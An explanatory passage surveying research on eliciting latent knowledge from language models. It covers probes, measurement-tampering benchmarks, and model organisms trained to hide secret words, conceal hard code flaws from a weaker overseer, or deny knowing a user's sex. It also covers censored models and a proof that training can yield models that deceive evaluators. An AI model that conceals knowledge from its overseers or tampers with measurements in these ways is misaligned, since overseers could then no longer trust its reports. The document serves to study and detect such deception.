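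The formula also can't distinguish truth from falsehood, because swapping them leaves the total unchanged. Someone has to decide which is which, usually with a few labelled examples. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models* (Mallen, Brumley and colleagues, 2023) cites a finding by Fabien Roger that this step alone can make some probes with random weights look accurate.

### Models that make Bob's mistakes

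To test such methods more fairly, Mallen and colleagues trained 96 models to answer correctly when the prompt contained the name "Alice" and to make a particular kind of mistake when it contained "Bob". In the addition task, for instance, the mistake was to add one to the first digit of the sum. When the prompt contained "Bob", the model would mark 23 + 45 = 78 as true and 23 + 45 = 68 as false.

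The researchers trained probes on easy questions with Alice's name and applied them to hard questions with Bob's. They measured how often a probe scored a randomly chosen true statement above a randomly chosen false one, so guessing would give 50%. A probe trained to follow Bob's answers got 53%, and one trained on correct answers in Alice's prompts got 87%. The best of the transferred probes got 79%, so it recovered

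(79 − 53) / (87 − 53) = 26/34

or about three-quarters of the gap. When the questions weren't harder than those in training, the best method recovered 89%.

Contrast-Consistent Search recovered 54% of the gap when the researchers trained it on Alice's easy questions, but only 15% when they trained it on all the questions. The 15% is a poor result because the method's main attraction is that it can learn from questions nobody has answered.

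The researchers also built an alarm, similar in spirit to the Alignment Research Center's anomaly detection, that learned what activations normally looked like on Alice's easy questions. It distinguished Bob's hard questions from Alice's with a score of 95% on the same kind of measure. It did worse on tasks where the model had barely learned Bob's mistakes, which suggests it was responding to the mistakes as well as to Bob's name.

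### A diamond in a Python program

The experiment closest to the SmartVault is by Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering*. They generated short Python programs in which a list, the "vault", starts with a diamond in it. A "protector" and a "robber" then make changes, and the program measures the greatest shine of anything in the vault, the greatest hardness, and whether the vault's printed description includes the word "Diamond". In one program, the protector adds a rock as hard as the diamond and rewrites the other two measurements so that they always pass. All three measurements therefore still pass after the robber takes the diamond.

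The researchers trained a small model to predict the measurements for 25,000 programs. In 5,000 of these, the measurements were always right. Of the other 20,000, about 8,000 passed all three measurements with the diamond in place, and about 2,000 passed only because of tampering. The task was to tell these two groups apart without training labels for where the diamond was.

One method started from programs whose measurements disagreed, such as a vault with the right shine but no "Diamond" in its description. A disagreement suggests that something interfered with at least one measurement. The researchers trained a probe to recognise such cases and then applied it to programs that passed every measurement. This and three other methods beat the simple alternatives. The paper's text describes all four as well below a probe trained on the true answers, but a summary table shows them close to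 it, so the size of the gap is unclear.

In another test, the model had to distinguish correct functions from ones that merely passed their tests. A function that should add two numbers but doubles the first one will pass if the only tests are 1 + 1 and 2 + 2. None of the methods did much better than the simple alternatives. The model was also fairly bad at predicting which tests would pass, so it may not have had the knowledge the methods were meant to find.

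The vault programs do test whether a method can recover the result of an action, but the text of each program determines where the diamond ends up, so the model needs to know only how Python works. Roger and colleagues also used stories about an AI system that plans to make a profit or to fool its auditors. The results of those plans would depend on the outside world, but nobody carried them out. GPT-4 supplied both the auditors' findings and the "true" result, so this test measured agreement with GPT-4's opinion.

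### Models trained to keep a secret

In *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained 20 models to give hints about a secret word without ever writing it. Asking for the word directly never worked. For 95% of the models, another model that read the hints guessed the word at least once in ten attempts, so the hints usually made the word fairly obvious.

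They also tried the *logit lens*, which treats a middle layer's activations as if they came from the last layer and turns them into token scores. For 75% of the models, the secret word was among the top five tokens in at least one of ten attempts.

*Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up by the same team, added two more kinds of secret. One model followed an encoded instruction without revealing the instruction. Another gave advice suited to a user of a particular sex while denying that it knew the user's sex. A smaller model, the auditor, then had to guess the secret using one method at a time.

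When the auditor asked directly, writing the start of a reply, such as "My secret is:", and letting the model finish it worked best. This gave success rates above 90% for the encoded instruction and the user's sex. Almost nothing worked on the secret word, though asking for it in another language improved results. Reading activations also helped, but less. A model can refuse a direct question without recalling the secret, so a probe or a logit lens may find no trace of it.

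The study also shows how easily an artificial secret can make a method look better than it is. For an earlier draft, the researchers trained some of the models only on conversations related to the secret. This left traces of the secret throughout the activations, which gave methods that read activations an unrealistic advantage. Mixing in ordinary conversations removed much of that advantage.

### Censored models

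Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026), in *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, looked for models that already hid something. Chinese developers train models to avoid or misrepresent subjects such as the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests, but the models sometimes answer correctly, so they must have at least some of the facts. The researchers chose 90 questions that often drew false answers, compiled more than 1,500 relevant facts from an uncensored model, and checked them with a third model.

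They asked each question ten times and counted a fact as recovered if the answers stated it more often than they contradicted it. One small Qwen model gave 26% of the facts, and 73% after further training on examples of honesty unrelated to the censored subjects. Since the examples didn't contain the missing facts, the model must have had them already.

Putting earlier questions and answers in the prompt also helped, even when they were ordinary and unrelated to honesty. Such methods may work by disrupting the censorship rather than making the model more honest. If so, their success gives little reason to expect the model to volunteer a fact that its training never taught it to suppress.

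Some methods that worked on artificial secrets did not work on real censorship. Getting a model to write the user's side of the conversation had worked well on the artificial secrets, but it made the censored models' answers less honest. No method removed all the false statements.

The researchers also asked the models to check their own answers, and the results depended on how they asked. When they presented an answer as another model's work, the censored models spotted falsehoods almost as well as an uncensored one. But when they asked the smaller model to confess to any false statements of its own, it confessed more often after truthful answers than after untruthful ones.

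### Hiding only what the overseer would miss

Methods for getting a model to reveal what it hides should be tested on models that don't reveal it easily. Finke, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, therefore built a model whose hidden knowledge is harder to elicit. It finds security flaws in code but reports only the kinds that a weaker model would also find.

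Before this training, the model found 71% of the hard flaws in the test, while the weaker model, which played the overseer, found 8%. Afterwards, it reported none of the hard flaws and 93% of the easy ones. It revealed nothing more in ten rounds of questioning by the overseer. Six comparison models, most of them built with earlier techniques, each revealed at least 31% of the hard flaws under the same questioning. Enough further training on unrelated conversations eventually stopped the model from concealing the hard flaws.

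This is closer to the situation that worries safety researchers, because the overseer couldn't find most of the hidden flaws. But Finke and colleagues sorted the flaws into easy and hard by type, so the model may have learned which types not to report instead of judging what the overseer would miss. The model also named the flaws in its private reasoning, where anyone with access could have read them. The researchers didn't try methods that read activations.

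### Telling the model who is judging

Evaluators make mistakes, so in *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026) add a description of the evaluator to each training example. Once the model is in use, they describe a much better evaluator and hope the model answers as if that evaluator were judging it.

In one experiment, a model judged whether a user had added two one-digit numbers correctly. Training rewarded it for accepting wrong answers, and a label gave the strength of that reward. With the label set to zero, the model accepted 21.6% of wrong answers, compared with 47.9% after training without labels. The 21.6% is an average over nine runs, only six of which learned to use the label.

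In the other experiment, the researchers trained a model on politically slanted articles, each labelled with its slant. When they asked for unbiased writing, a grader judged the model's writing even-handed 64.8% of the time, compared with 49.8% without the labels. The model had scored 82.0% before this training, so the labels offset only part of the drop, although the original model also refused more often.

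Both experiments suit the method because the researchers could describe exactly what was wrong with the evaluator. The company with the shared email addresses couldn't have done this because it didn't know what its evaluators were missing. It could have asked the model to imagine an evaluator who knew everything, but neither experiment shows whether that would have led the model to report the missing fact.

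### What the models were hiding

The experiments differ in how close they come to the problem of foreseeing results.

| Study | What the model had to know | Was it the result of an action? | Where the false or missing answers came from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mallen and colleagues | Sums, facts about cities and similar | No | The researchers' training |
| Roger and colleagues, vault | Where the diamond ended up | Yes, inside a short program | Tampering that the researchers wrote; the model hid nothing |
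| Cywiński and colleagues | A word, an instruction, the user's sex | No | The researchers' training |
| Casademunt and colleagues | Recorded political facts | No | The developers' censorship |
| Finke and colleagues | Flaws in code | Partly, since a flaw affects what code can do | The researchers' training |
| Harris and colleagues | Sums | No | A habit of agreeing, which training rewarded |

In every case, the researchers had an answer to score against. This was hard to avoid because, as Mallen and colleagues point out, they would have no correct answers to measure progress against if even experts struggled with the questions.

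### Facts that no human can confirm

A probe that worked as a human simulator could get a perfect score on Mallen and colleagues' test, because the test can distinguish the truth from Bob's mistakes but not from the beliefs of the people who wrote the answer key.

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, prove a general version of this point. They call an answer *honest* if it is the one the model itself considers most probable. Formally, an honest answer *y* about some fact Y satisfies

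P_model(Y = *y* | what the model observes) ≥ P_model(Y = *y*′ | what the model observes)

for every other possible answer *y*′. Suppose an evaluator's feedback is always right during training but would be wrong in some later situation. If the training method has no preference between models that do equally well on that feedback, it may produce the equivalent of a human simulator instead of an honest model.

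If the evaluator also makes mistakes during training, and the model can learn to predict them, the theorem implies that every model that does as well as possible on the feedback is dishonest.

The first result shows only that a dishonest model is possible. Real training does favour some solutions over others, such as simpler ones, and this might favour honesty. The theorem also covers only methods based on a model's behaviour, so it doesn't rule out training that uses activations. But it means that a perfect record on questions people can check doesn't guarantee honest answers on the rest.

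Facts that people know may also be easier to find inside a model. Many documents state the capital of France or describe what happened in Tiananmen Square. No document describes what a new program will do to one company's records, so a model might represent that prediction quite differently, and a probe trained on familiar facts might miss it. Even for familiar facts, rewording the question can shift the activations, as *Do Correct Answers Have Stable Latent Knowledge Support?* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured in 16 models.

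Some methods can only be used if the correct answer is already known. *MechELK* (Park, Choi and colleagues, 2026) reports recovering the right answer 84.7% of the time. But its method compares the activations for the correct answer with those for wrong ones, then adjusts the model in whatever direction makes the correct answer more likely, so this score isn't evidence that the method would work when the answer is unknown.

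The successes are still some evidence, since Mallen and colleagues' probes worked on harder questions than the ones they were trained on, which is one requirement for a useful method. The failures are more informative, because a method that can't recover a secret word is unlikely to recover a planner's knowledge of mosquitoes.

### Hiding the outcome from the evaluators

A more direct experiment would withhold the true outcome from the evaluators but not from the experimenters. Roger and colleagues did part of this by keeping the diamond's location out of training. Researchers could extend their approach to real software and human evaluators.

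Suppose the experimenters collect 400 programs for moving customer records, each with a copy of the old database. They run every program in a sandbox and keep the results hidden. The model can read the program and the database, while the evaluators see only the program and a report from standard tests. The experimenters then train a probe or a questioning method using only the evaluators' judgements, including the mistaken ones.

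Suppose 40 of the programs lose records in ways the evaluators don't notice, and the evaluators judge the other 360 correctly. A method that copies the evaluators' judgments will be right 90% of the time but catch none of the 40. Recall and false alarms therefore matter more here than accuracy, as they did for the guardrails.

The experimenters would also need evidence that the model foresaw the losses, or they would learn little about the method from a failure. They could train a separate copy of the model on the true results and see whether it can identify the 40 programs. This copy might learn something the original didn't know, so they should also check whether the original correctly predicts later events that depend on the loss, such as a customer's failed login.

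They could then repeat the experiment with evaluators of different ability, from beginners to database specialists. If a method catches most of the losses that each group misses, that is some reason to expect it to work a little beyond the specialists' ability too. If it catches few losses that its own evaluators missed, the model is probably just imitating them.

For questions about people, the experimenters could ask the model before anyone knows the answer. The company could record what the model predicts, and what each method gets it to report, before asking 1,000 customers to choose new passwords. The answer couldn't have been in the training data or influenced the experimenters' choice of method. But they would have to wait for the result, and this works only for outcomes that someone eventually measures. They couldn't score the model's prediction if a plan's effects took 50 years to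 appear, or if nobody would recognise them as effects of the plan.
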